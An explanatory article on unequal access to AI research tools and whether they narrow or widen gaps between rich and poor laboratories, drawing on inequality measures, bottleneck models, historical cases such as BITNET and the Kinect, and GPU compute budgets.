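# Unequal access to AI research tools and the gap between rich and poor laboratories

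## What unequal access means and how it is measured

AI research tools are programs, built on machine learning, that do part of a researcher's work. They search the literature, write code, predict the shapes of molecules and propose hypotheses, and some of them choose the next experiment and send it to a robot. Laboratories differ widely in which of these tools they can use and in what they can do with the output. (A laboratory, in this sense, is any research group in a university, a company or a public institute, whether or not it owns a bench.)

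People who study science disagree about whether AI research tools will narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories. Low prices could help poorer laboratories catch up. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, puts the cost of a complete paper from The AI Scientist, a program that takes a machine-learning project from idea to manuscript, at roughly 15 dollars. But other systems may favor laboratories with more money. FARS, also covered in the survey, used 11.4 billion tokens to write 100 papers in 228 hours. Companies usually bill for language models by the token, a unit of text, so a group that wants to work at that rate needs a budget for about 114 million tokens a paper. Neither figure measures the quality of the papers. The survey also found that such systems did not yet consistently meet the acceptance standards of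 major venues, so any measure that counts papers should be used with some care.

### Four kinds of tool

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sorts scientific AI into four overlapping classes, from prediction models to integrated systems that form and test their own hypotheses. A slightly different division works better for comparing access. It separates chat assistants from agents, because they need such different budgets, and groups all systems that include robots together.

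A chat assistant answers one request at a time, and the user directs the work. For example, a chemist who writes English as a second language can paste in a draft and get it back in fluent prose. This proofreading used to cost money for every manuscript, and a review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), treats those fees as an informal barrier to publication in lower-income countries. It cites Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), who found the largest gains in output among researchers who are not native English speakers.

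A specialised prediction model does a single job. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, so a group that studies one of them can look up the structure without running the program.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using search, code or laboratory equipment. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) distinguishes agents from assistants by the length and autonomy of the task. Google's Co-Scientist is a set of agents that generate, compare and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked it for three existing drugs that might work against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, and picked two more himself from the literature. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that his own two picks showed no benefit in his tests on live human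 liver cells. Two of the drugs Co-Scientist recommended did reduce fibrosis, according to the team's paper, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025). The comparison involved only a few drugs, and Google makes the tool, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and a similar system called Robin both stress that a scientist stays involved.

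In an automated laboratory, robots handle the materials. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments, using each result to pick the next one. A cloud laboratory lets customers operate the robots remotely for a fee. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a combination of the two. The company connected its model GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory and used it to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and cut production cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result. OpenAI tested only one protein, and people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols.

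### What the tools draw on

Which AI research tools a laboratory can use depends on its compute, model access, data and instruments. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. Researchers usually count it in GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI models run) or GPU hours. Model access is the permission and money to use a model that somebody else trained. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, which companies tend to run on their own servers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, don't require permission but still require compute. Some data is proprietary, meaning that its owner withholds it or sells it under restrictive terms. Instruments range from pipettes to robot arms.

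The four examples use these in very different proportions. Proofreading takes a subscription and an internet connection. Looking up a protein takes even less, though somebody first had to assemble the data and pay for the training. Peltz needed model access and liver cells in which to test the suggestions. The protein run needed a frontier model, a library of published papers and a large robotic laboratory.

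Governments have started to plan around much the same resources. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order, instructs the US Secretary of Energy to bring supercomputers, AI models and agents, datasets (including proprietary ones) and tools for automated experiments onto a single platform. The order also requires strict vetting of outside users and collaborators, so a shared platform can still exclude many laboratories.

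### Access and returns

People in this debate often confuse access, meaning who can get a tool, with returns, meaning who gains more from the tool once everybody has it.

Peltz's drugs illustrate the difference. Suppose Google gave Co-Scientist free of charge to every group that works on the liver. Access would be equal, but a group without human liver cells in culture could not test the drugs it suggested. Economists call the cells a complementary resource, something else a tool needs in order to be useful.

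The argument that AI democratises science assumes that lack of access is the main obstacle, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* points out. The review cites an analysis by Khan and colleagues (2025) of more than 230,000 articles, which found that authors from the global South adopted AI writing tools more aggressively than Western authors. Western authors still accumulated more citations, and the visibility of non-Western work rose only modestly. So for writing tools, at least, access does not look like the main obstacle. But writing assistants are among the cheapest AI tools, and their spread is poor evidence about access to GPUs or robots.

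*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), about AI agents in the social sciences, puts a typical subscription at 20 dollars a month and one full run of a 16-phase research pipeline at 5 to 15 dollars. It calls these sums meaningful barriers at poor institutions. A single run is affordable almost anywhere, but a project that goes through many versions can easily reach a hundred runs, which cost 500 to 1,500 dollars. The paper also names three axes of inequality besides money, which are language (the training data lean towards English), technical skill and field. These affect returns at least as much as access does. A sociologist who cannot use a command line, for example, may have a subscription and get little out of it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that even reliable internet and electricity are not available everywhere.

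How much researchers benefit from an AI tool also depends on whether using it makes others trust them less. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) objects that discussions of fairness usually consider only who can afford the better model. Journals and research groups that use AI detectors risk falsely flagging non-native English speakers. These researchers also seem to benefit most from language help, and suspicion may offset some of that benefit.

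### The Matthew effect

Science was unequal long before AI, and part of that inequality reinforces itself. This is usually called the Matthew effect, a name from the Columbia sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1968 article *The Matthew Effect in Science*. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened both when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together and when the two made the same discovery independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He considered the laureates good witnesses because they benefited from the unfairness they described.

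One of his cases is almost an experiment. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name. When the committee learned that he had written it, they decided the paper had merit.

Merton's effect strictly concerns recognition, but he added that honoured scientists also get more facilities for their work. He used the phrase "cumulative advantage" for the same process among institutions. Centres with a record of excellence receive far larger resources, and their prestige attracts the most promising students. Six American universities produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. Those figures alone cannot separate the effect of advantage from that of talent, because the top universities were also good at spotting future laureates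 early and keeping them, as Merton showed.

Citations and a known name generally help researchers win grants. Grants pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who write papers with the professor, and the papers bring more citations. Researchers who miss an early grant also tend to apply less often afterwards, so the gap can grow even if reviewers are impartial.

Research funding is concentrated. Older figures in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* show that 1% of the investigators funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, received 11% of its research project money, and 10% received 40%.

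*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on the link between staff and productivity. It followed 78,802 American professors at 262 universities, which it ranked by prestige within each discipline. In fields where professors lead research groups, the top tenth of universities had on average 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the bottom tenth, but these researchers were hardly more productive per head at elite universities. To get closer to cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues compared matched professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who had moved to universities with more funded staff had groups about 0.9 members larger than those who had moved to universities with fewer. This comparison tests only the effect on group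 size, and the link from group size to papers rests on regressions, but the findings are consistent with each other.

AI agents are relevant to this link because they do some of the work that graduate students do. They could make a small group less dependent on staff it cannot afford, but they could also become another advantage that groups with large grants can buy.

### The Gini coefficient, and which gap is widening

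To say whether inequality grows, one needs a number for it. The most common is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one holder has everything. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it through two strangers who meet in the street and compare incomes. The Gini is the gap one should expect between them, divided by twice the average income. For $n$ laboratories with outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean output $\bar{x}$:

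$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

If five laboratories publish 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 papers a year, the mean is 4. The gaps between the ten possible pairs are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 11, 11, 2, 10 and 8, which add up to 50. The formula for the Gini coefficient counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each laboratory with itself, so the average gap is 100 divided by 25, or 4. Dividing that by twice the mean gives a Gini coefficient of 4/8 = 0.5.

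(If one leaves out the pairings of a laboratory with itself, as some studies do, the same figures give 0.625. For large populations the difference vanishes. For five laboratories, or for a few dozen countries, it pays to check which version somebody used.)

If five laboratories that publish 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 papers all get an AI tool that doubles their output, they will publish 2, 2, 4, 8 and 24. The Gini coefficient stays at 0.5 because the mean and every gap have doubled. But the distance between the top laboratory and the bottom two has grown from 11 papers to 22. Reports that inequality has not changed and reports that the leaders are pulling away are both right, because the first describe the relative gap and the second the absolute gap.

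Different assumptions about the tool pull the measures apart in other ways:

| Effect of the tool | Papers per laboratory | Gini | Top minus bottom | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2, 4, 12 | 0.50 | 11 | 12 |
| Everyone doubles | 2, 2, 4, 8, 24 | 0.50 | 22 | 12 |
| Everyone gains two papers | 3, 3, 4, 6, 14 | 0.33 | 11 | 4.7 |
| The smaller four triple, the largest doubles | 3, 3, 6, 12, 24 | 0.43 | 21 | 8 |

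In the last row, the tool helps the small laboratories proportionally more and the Gini falls, but the top laboratory's lead nearly doubles, from 11 papers to 21. The claim that "the gap is widening" therefore means little unless the measure is specified. It is not obvious which measure deserves more attention. If a grant committee ranks applicants by number of papers, the larger lead counts for more, whatever the ratio. If the worry is that small laboratories will vanish from the literature, their share of all papers is the better guide.

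The Gini also responds more to changes around the middle of a distribution than to changes at the very top. Our World in Data shows cases where the share of the richest 1% changed a great deal while the Gini changed modestly. A handful of companies could therefore pull far ahead of all other laboratories without changing the Gini much, so the share held by the top few is worth checking too.

### Gaps between whom

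Researchers have computed Gini coefficients for AI papers in the same way, and the results depend on the unit they compare, the coarsest being the country. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses another inequality measure, the mean log deviation, which divides mean output by each unit's output and averages the logarithms of these ratios. It finds that inequality between countries in publications on AI and on supercomputing rose sharply over the past decade, while other fields stayed comparatively stable or became slightly less concentrated. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds high rates of AI adoption by scientists per head of population in nearly every world region except Sub-Saharan Africa. Both findings can hold because using AI in science is different from publishing research on AI or supercomputing.

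A second gap, between industry and universities, is usually measured by how many GPUs each side has. Among universities, the gap in staff varies by field. Zhang and colleagues found that the top tenth's advantage in funded researchers per professor was 1.4-fold in psychology and 8.2-fold in biology.

The finest level of comparison is within a single university, where two groups on the same corridor may have the same library and network but use AI very differently. National statistics miss these differences. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* describes how scientists who benefit greatly from AI set a new, inflated baseline for everyone around them. A doctoral student in the next lab, whose supervisor distrusts the tools or will not pay for them, then has to meet that baseline without them.

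## When a research tool narrows gaps between laboratories and when it widens them

Two laboratories that adopt the same AI research tool rarely benefit equally. The tool speeds up only part of their work. The gap between them narrows if the rest of the poor laboratory's work can keep pace with that part and the rich laboratory's can't, and it widens if the reverse is true.

### Research as a chain of steps

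Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a chain of four steps. A team comes up with a question, has an idea that might answer it, designs something specific to test, and tests it. Their main example is a drug. The question is how to treat a malfunctioning protein, the idea is a family of small molecules that might bind to it, the design is one molecule from that family, and the test shows whether it binds. The three economists then multiply the productivities of the steps:

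$$\omega = \alpha \, \beta \, \gamma \, \delta$$

Here $\omega$ is the overall productivity of research, $\alpha$ is the chance that the team finds a question in a given period, and $\beta$ measures how good the team is at finding new ideas by combining existing ones. The chance that a candidate design passes its test is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the number of tests that one scientist can run per period.

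Agrawal and colleagues think AI has shown the most potential at the design step. A chemist who picks molecules at random from a huge set will almost never find the right one, but a model trained on molecules that worked can suggest much better candidates. If each test succeeds with probability $\gamma$, a team needs $1/\gamma$ tests on average to find a success. Suppose a model raises $\gamma$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. A laboratory that can run 100 tests a year then goes from one expected success to five, and one that can run 1,000 goes from 10 to 50.

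If a laboratory's output is the product of its productivity at each step of research, a tool that improves one step by the same factor everywhere leaves the ratio between laboratories unchanged. The ratio changes only if some laboratories get a better tool than others. Suppose two laboratories publish 2 and 10 papers a year, and a tool triples the productivity of one step in both. They will then publish 6 and 30. If the poorer laboratory can only afford a version that improves the step by a factor of 1.5, it will publish 3, and the ratio will double from 5 to 10. If research worked this way, anyone worried about inequality should worry almost entirely about access to tools.

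But the formula leaves out a common problem in poor laboratories, which is that they can't always run every test they need. To keep things simple, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team always has enough scientists to do so. This assumption is reasonable for explaining how AI changes the productivity of science as a whole, but it poorly describes a group with one technician and a long waiting list for the microscope.

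### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if each makes the other more valuable, as with Co-Scientist and the liver cells in Peltz's laboratory. An AI research tool can substitute for one input and complement another. AlphaFold replaces much of the slow work of finding a protein's shape, but it also makes biologists who can check its predictions more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues cite Cavalli (2024), who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived.

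If a job needs several complementary inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one limits how much gets done. Some economists call these scarce steps weak links. Jones (2026), in a calculation that Agrawal and colleagues also cite, finds that even unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The other two thirds of the work would still need doing, and moving all the freed resources there would increase output by half.

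The following example is illustrative and takes bottlenecks to the extreme. Each laboratory has a capacity for analysis and a capacity for experiments, and every paper uses up one unit of each. So:

$$\text{papers} = \min(\text{analysis capacity}, \text{experiment capacity})$$

A poor laboratory publishes 2 papers a year and a rich one publishes 10. An AI tool then triples the analysis capacity of both.

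| | Poor laboratory (analysis, experiments) | Rich laboratory (analysis, experiments) | Papers before | Papers after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2, 4 | 10, 12 | 2 and 10 | 4 and 12 | 5 → 3 |
| Case A, but the poor laboratory's tool only gives 1.5 times the analysis | 2, 4 | 10, 12 | 2 and 10 | 3 and 12 | 5 → 4 |
| Case B | 2, 2 | 10, 30 | 2 and 10 | 2 and 30 | 5 → 15 |

In case A, the poor laboratory had the equipment for 4 papers but could only analyse enough data for 2. The tool lets it use the idle equipment, so its output doubles. The rich laboratory was already close to the limit of its experiments, so it gains only 20%. In case B, the poor laboratory has no idle equipment. The tool raises its analysis capacity from 2 papers to 6, but it still publishes 2. The rich laboratory had 20 papers' worth of experiments that nobody had time to analyse, and now it publishes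 all of them.

One can turn this into a rule. Call a laboratory's slack $s$ its experiment capacity divided by its analysis capacity, and let the tool multiply analysis by $m$. As long as analysis was the bottleneck to begin with, output grows by whichever of $m$ and $s$ is smaller. If $R$ is the ratio of the rich laboratory's papers to the poor one's, then:

$$R_{\text{after}} = R_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\min(m_{\text{rich}}, s_{\text{rich}})}{\min(m_{\text{poor}}, s_{\text{poor}})}$$

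In case A the slack is 1.2 for the rich laboratory and 2 for the poor one, which gives 5 × 1.2 / 2 = 3. In case B the slack is 3 for the rich laboratory and 1 for the poor one, which gives 5 × 3 / 1 = 15.

With equal access, the tool narrows the ratio only if the rich laboratory runs out of experiments first. In case A, a weak tool that raised analysis by 10% would leave the ratio at 5, because both laboratories would still have equipment to spare. With a very strong tool, analysis would no longer limit output, and each laboratory would publish as much as its experiments allowed. The ratio would be 12/4 = 3 in case A and 30/2 = 15 in case B. Once a tool is good enough, inequality in papers becomes inequality in whatever is still scarce. Such a tool helps the poor laboratory catch up if experiments are more evenly spread than analysis was, and puts it further behind if they are less evenly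 spread.

Unequal access also matters less here than in the multiplying model. In case A, the poor laboratory produces one fewer paper with the weaker version than with the stronger one, but the ratio still falls from 5 to 4. In case B, no version helps the poor laboratory, even a free one.

The example is too strict in one important way. It assumes that analysis never saves an experiment, whereas a good design model does exactly that. Suppose the tool in case B also halves the number of experiments that each paper needs. The poor laboratory can then publish 4 papers, the rich one still publishes 30, and the ratio is 7.5. That is worse than 5 but much better than 15. A tool that produces more hypotheses to test therefore does less for a laboratory short of equipment than a tool that tells it which tests to skip. (Laboratories can also move money from analysis to experiments over time, but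 this is easier for a group that was paying three analysts than for one where the professor did the analysis in the evenings.)

### People who know how to use the tool

Skill also complements AI tools. Agrawal and colleagues divide scientists into ordinary scientists and AI experts, who know their field and can also use the tools well. As AI becomes useful for more tasks, the experts take over work from ordinary scientists, and the pay gap grows. Training more experts lowers what each can charge, which narrows the gap, and it also raises total output. Agrawal and colleagues warn that if the expertise stays in a few elite laboratories, those who hold it could collect large premiums.

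If everyone has the tools and scientists differ only in other skills, AI can "open" a task, so that people without narrow technical training can do it, or "close" it, so that only a few specialists can use the tool well. In the social sciences, AI that helps with statistics might open data analysis to many more researchers. In theoretical physics, it might help only those who can already formulate a precise hypothesis.

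Making a research task accessible to more people doesn't guarantee less inequality. Agrawal and colleagues present a model in which total output depends mostly on the steps with too few people, while inequality in pay depends on how far people crowd into a few steps. AI could raise output by filling the gaps in data analysis, but also increase pay inequality if everyone moves into coming up with ideas, where a few people with exceptional judgment earn much more than the rest. They present these predictions as questions for researchers to test.

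### Funding that feeds on itself

The examples so far cover a single year. But this year's papers affect next year's funding, so the effect of a tool can grow or fade over time. As another illustration, let $R$ be the ratio of two laboratories' funding, and suppose that each funding round raises it to the power $g$:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t^{\,g}$$

If $g$ is 1, the ratio stays the same. If $g$ is above 1, funders reward a lead more than proportionally, and if it is below 1, less than proportionally. Suppose two laboratories split the money 60:40, a ratio of 1.5. At $g = 1.2$, the ratio after five rounds is 1.5 to the power 1.2⁵, or about 2.74, a split of about 73:27. At $g = 0.8$, the ratio falls to about 1.14, a split of about 53:47.

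Suppose that an AI tool helps the poorer laboratory and narrows the split from 60:40 to 56:44, and that funding then follows $g = 1.2$. Because the funding advantage compounds, this one-time improvement delays the widening of the gap but doesn't prevent it. After four rounds, the richer laboratory's lead is larger than it was before the tool arrived. After five, the split is about 65:35, compared with 73:27 without the tool.

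There is good evidence that grants lead to more grants, though real funding doesn't follow a neat power law. *Fault Lines*, Eads and Dokshin's analysis of AI and inequality in quantitative social science, cites a study of young Dutch researchers by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018). The study compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with nearly identical applicants who narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding.

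### BITNET and the universities in the middle

The best way to test this logic is to study earlier tools that suddenly became cheap. One was BITNET, an early computer network that carried email and files between universities. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981. By 1990, 225 of the American universities that published in leading electrical engineering journals had joined. Because they joined in different years and the dates are on record, economists can compare universities that had the network with those that did not yet have it.

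Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, collected 16,495 papers published between 1981 and 1991 in seven of these journals and examined all 36,315 possible pairs of the 270 American universities that appeared in them. Once both universities in a pair had BITNET, they became about 40% more likely to write papers together, after adjusting for things like research spending and the number of doctorates. Joint papers did not become more common before both universities had joined, or when only one of them had, so it is less likely that the increase came simply from universities becoming more ambitious.

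The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb sorted the universities into three tiers of 90 by how much National Science Foundation funding they had received. Pairs of a top-tier and a middle-tier university became 133% more likely to collaborate. Collaboration did not increase significantly between two top-tier universities or in any pair that included a bottom-tier university. Total output in these journals rose only in the middle tier. The published version, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), also identifies the middle tier as the main beneficiary.

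Agrawal and Goldfarb attribute this to specialisation. Top universities had the grants, lasers and simulators. Researchers at middle-tier universities had the skills and equipment for some of the steps, and BITNET let them receive the data and do the analysis. The effect was largest for universities close to each other, such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area, probably because email works best between people who also meet. A laboratory could now contribute some links of the chain without having them all.

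AI may weaken this route. The middle tier benefited because it offered things the top tier wanted, including data analysis. If an AI agent does the analysis, a rich laboratory has less reason to send its data to a middle-tier laboratory nearby.

The seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so they can show who got a larger share but not whether science as a whole became more productive. Agrawal and Goldfarb also could not rule out every other cause. In the same decades the US government was deliberately moving money towards the middle tier, and the ten largest institutions' share of federal research funding fell from 37% in 1958 to 20% in 1990. This policy is also an example of a country choosing something like a $g$ below 1.

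### More papers in the middle, better journals at the top

*The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,771 American life scientists for up to 25 years and recorded when each one's university joined the BITNET computer network. On average, the network made no significant difference to how much they published, but its effect varied by university rank and gender. At universities ranked 26 to 50, scientists published 17% more once they had the network. Those at lower-ranked universities published 6% more, and those in the top 25 did not gain. Women's output rose by about 13%, while men's barely changed. The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), covers 3,114 scientists and calls information technology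 "an equalizing force".

There is good evidence that the middle tier caught up, but only in the number of papers and coauthors. In the working paper, scientists in the top 25 started to publish in journals with an 11% higher average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), and scientists in the other tiers did not. The gap therefore narrowed in the number of papers and coauthors but widened in journal prestige.

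Access to BITNET was also uneven. Nearly all of the top 25 universities had it within about five years, but by 1990 only half of those outside the top 50 did. The 6% gain at lower-ranked universities applies only to scientists whose university had joined.

Ding and colleagues mention two similar cases in which the barrier was permission or supply. The chemical company DuPont had restricted the use of certain genetically engineered mice until an agreement with the National Institutes of Health loosened the rules. Citations to the original papers on the mice then grew faster at institutions that had never worked with the mice than at those that had. When biological materials moved into public collections, researchers outside the top 50 universities benefited more than those inside. Both results fit case A, because many laboratories had the people and benches to use the mice or the materials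 but lacked the right to get them.

### The Kinect and the newcomers

The Kinect is the closest of these precedents to AI, because it automated skilled work. Microsoft launched it in November 2010 as a controller for its Xbox games console. It tracked the player's movements in three dimensions, and within a week a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, had written free software that let any computer read its data. The Kinect cost $150. Motion-sensing researchers had previously paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a 3D camera and had to write their own complicated programs to track movement.

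*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) uses papers in a large engineering database to compare motion-sensing researchers with others who had similar records, for example in output and number of coauthors, over the four years before and the four years after the launch of Microsoft Kinect. Specialists who had already published on motion sensing increased their output by 9% relative to their matches. Researchers who entered the field only after the launch increased theirs by 65%.

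The newcomers' raw average rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their matches' fell from 1.09 to 1.02. The specialists' average rose from 1.18 to 1.25, while their matches' fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The newcomers started slightly behind the specialists and ended up well ahead. They also published more on subjects unrelated to motion sensing.

The 65% estimate is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis define newcomers as people who went on to publish about motion sensing, which leaves out anyone who bought a Kinect but published nothing on the subject. The definition also favours people who would have had a productive few years anyway, and matching on past output can't fully correct for that. They also measured a gap in expertise, not money, and a newcomer to motion sensing could easily be a professor with a large budget.

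Furman and Teodoridis can't fully separate the effects of the drop in price and the drop in required skill. They think skill mattered more, but they admit that newcomers might not have experimented with a sensor that cost $10,000.

An earlier paper by Teodoridis, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), shows that the cheap sensor reduced research teams' need for motion-sensing specialists. Experts from other fields came in by working with generalists, whose broad knowledge could connect those fields to motion sensing.

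*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022), a later study of BITNET, found something similar for inventors. Those with links to universities patented substantially more after the network arrived, and new teams produced most of the increase. The network was more useful to inventors who had good contacts.

BITNET and the Kinect are of limited use for predicting the effects of some AI research tools, because spending more on the older tools brought little extra benefit. A Kinect cost a poor laboratory the same $150 as a rich one, and the rich one gained little by buying fifty. A monthly subscription to a chat assistant is roughly like that. An AI agent billed by the token is different, since a laboratory with a hundred times the budget can run a hundred times as many agents. In the rule above, $m$ was the same for everyone in the 1980s, but with agents it can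 depend on the budget.

### The case that AI levels the field

Rich research groups have always had help that poor ones lacked. A sociologist in a large department can give data cleaning to a research assistant and can probably ask an expert colleague about a problem with a statistical model. A sociologist at a small teaching college may have neither kind of help. Some argue that AI narrows this gap because it now does much of this work for nearly everyone at a low price.

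Eads and Dokshin give a fair account of the argument that AI narrows the gap between laboratories, though they end up rejecting it. The argument is that AI can replace research assistants, computing infrastructure and collaborators who know the methods, or make them cheaper. Eads and Dokshin agree that one researcher can now do text analysis, web scraping and fairly sophisticated regressions in an afternoon, without special training. A sociologist at a college gains more from this than one in a large department, who already had the help.

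There is evidence for this beyond the Kinect. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, experiments on writing and coding tasks found the largest gains among less-skilled workers. The pattern also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that elite professors' advantage lies largely in how many junior researchers they have, since a cheap substitute for those helpers should reduce that advantage.

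The argument's weakest assumption is that a poor researcher with the same tool is in the same position as a rich one. Eads and Dokshin cite a field study of software engineers in which colleagues judged people who used AI as less competent, and the penalty was about twice as large for women as for men. People who expect to be judged like that may avoid the tool or hide their use of it. The researcher at the college also has nobody to check the output. If AI replaces the assistant, that's a clear gain, but an experienced colleague also notices when somebody is asking the wrong question.

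### The case that new scarcities replace old ones

Eads and Dokshin disagree with the argument that research tools will level science. "Inequality is a permanent state of the technological frontier," they write, reasoning that a skill is worth a lot only while it is rare. Training a word embedding model, which turns words into numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings, used to make a paper in the social sciences stand out. If a tool lets everyone do it in an afternoon, it no longer does, and the rewards go to researchers who can build or criticise such models.

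Eads and Dokshin expect AI to divide researchers into some who direct the tools and many who run procedures they don't fully understand. They compare this to the change from the nineteenth-century machinist, who decided how to cut each piece of metal, to the twentieth-century operator of a computer-controlled machine, who ran a program somebody else wrote. Established researchers learned to clean data and write code before AI could do it, so they can tell when its output looks wrong. Students who never learn these skills may depend on the tool for their whole careers.

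Using AI tools doesn't have to weaken researchers' skills. Eads and Dokshin point out that when American schools adopted calculators, pupils did not become worse at arithmetic as long as they learned the basics first. Training could therefore help keep the gap between laboratories small, but it could also widen the gap if only well-staffed departments have time to teach students to work without the tools first.

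Finally, they argue that the researchers who turn AI into output fastest, and so raise the output expected of everyone else, tend to be those with grants, assistants and proprietary data. People with heavy teaching loads or children to look after then have to meet the higher standard. Reviewers' time is also limited, and AI doesn't give anyone a larger share of it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a simulation by Jiang (2025) in which AI sharply increases submissions to journals. Early adopters gain at first, but then acceptance rates fall for everyone, and junior faculty at less prestigious institutions lose the most. Agrawal and colleagues report a related worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will rely on the author's name and university instead.

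This is a strong argument that some inequality will be permanent, but it doesn't establish how much. At least one large advantage has disappeared. Agrawal and Goldfarb cite Kim, Morse and Zingales (2006), who found that belonging to an elite university made economists significantly more productive in the 1970s, less so in the 1980s, and not at all in the 1990s. Elite departments presumably still had better-known names and better-paid professors, but poorer departments would benefit from closing a gap like that one. Eads and Dokshin also say that the outcome depends on choices about evaluation that researchers are making now, often by default, and not on the technology alone.

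Both sides expect AI to make some scarce skills common, but they disagree about what will be scarce afterwards and who will have it. The same question separates case A from case B, and the answer is likely to differ between fields. Clever researchers at poor universities have a chance if the next scarce thing is good judgment about which questions to ask, but most of them don't if it is a large automated laboratory.

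In machine-learning research, AI coding agents fairly clearly give more help to groups with more computing power. Agrawal and colleagues note that researchers in this field can test a design by running code on a high-performance cluster, and can run thousands of experiments a day. How many experiments a group can run therefore depends largely on the computing power it can get. An agent that writes the code for a hundred experiments is little help to a group that can only afford to run two.

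## Computing power and the public programmes that share it

AI research ranges from projects that run on a single desktop computer to projects that need more computing power than almost any university has. Several governments now give researchers free computing time, which should help poorer groups the most if they apply.

### What a few GPUs can do

Researchers use computing power to train models, to adapt models that somebody else trained, to run them, and to simulate physical systems. Training a model from scratch, or pre-training, usually takes the most. The model's parameters start as random numbers, and the computer adjusts them repeatedly as it works through a large dataset. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model by continuing to adjust its parameters on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Running a model leaves its parameters unchanged, so a single answer takes little computing power,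 but a project may need millions of answers. Simulations use known equations to calculate, for example, how the atoms in a molecule move, and they took up much of the time on supercomputers long before AI did.

*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) gives a full account of its GPU hours. fMRI is a type of brain scan that follows activity over time, and a foundation model is a general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The project used about 10,347 GPU hours, of which pre-training took 91.5% and testing the models on particular tasks took 883 hours. Much smaller jobs are also common. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) logs two in which training and testing a small model took about 4.5 GPU hours, with roughly half the time spent running the model.

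The last column of this table shows how long each job would take on four GPUs running continuously, if the work divides evenly among them.

| Job | GPU hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test one small model | 4.5 | 1 hour |
| Pre-train and test brain models on 32,414 recordings | 686 | 7 days |
| Test all the pre-trained brain models on particular tasks | 883 | 9 days |
| Pre-train and test brain models on 63,401 recordings | 4,791 | 50 days |
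| The whole brain-scan project | 10,347 | 108 days |

A group with four GPUs could do everything in the table if it were willing to wait, but a mistake in the largest set of runs could delay it by seven weeks. The brain-scan project also ran mostly on Nvidia A800s, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Older cards would take longer, and some models wouldn't fit in their memory.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, nearly all of them accepted at eight leading conferences. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to about 46. For example, 99 papers using four GPUs each and one using 4,250 would give the same median and mean.

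Hao and colleagues found that only pre-training papers, which made up 13% of the total, used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Another 36% adapted existing models and 49% studied how to run them. Meta's Llama models were the most popular. They are open-weight, so the groups that used them did not need to pay for the original training.

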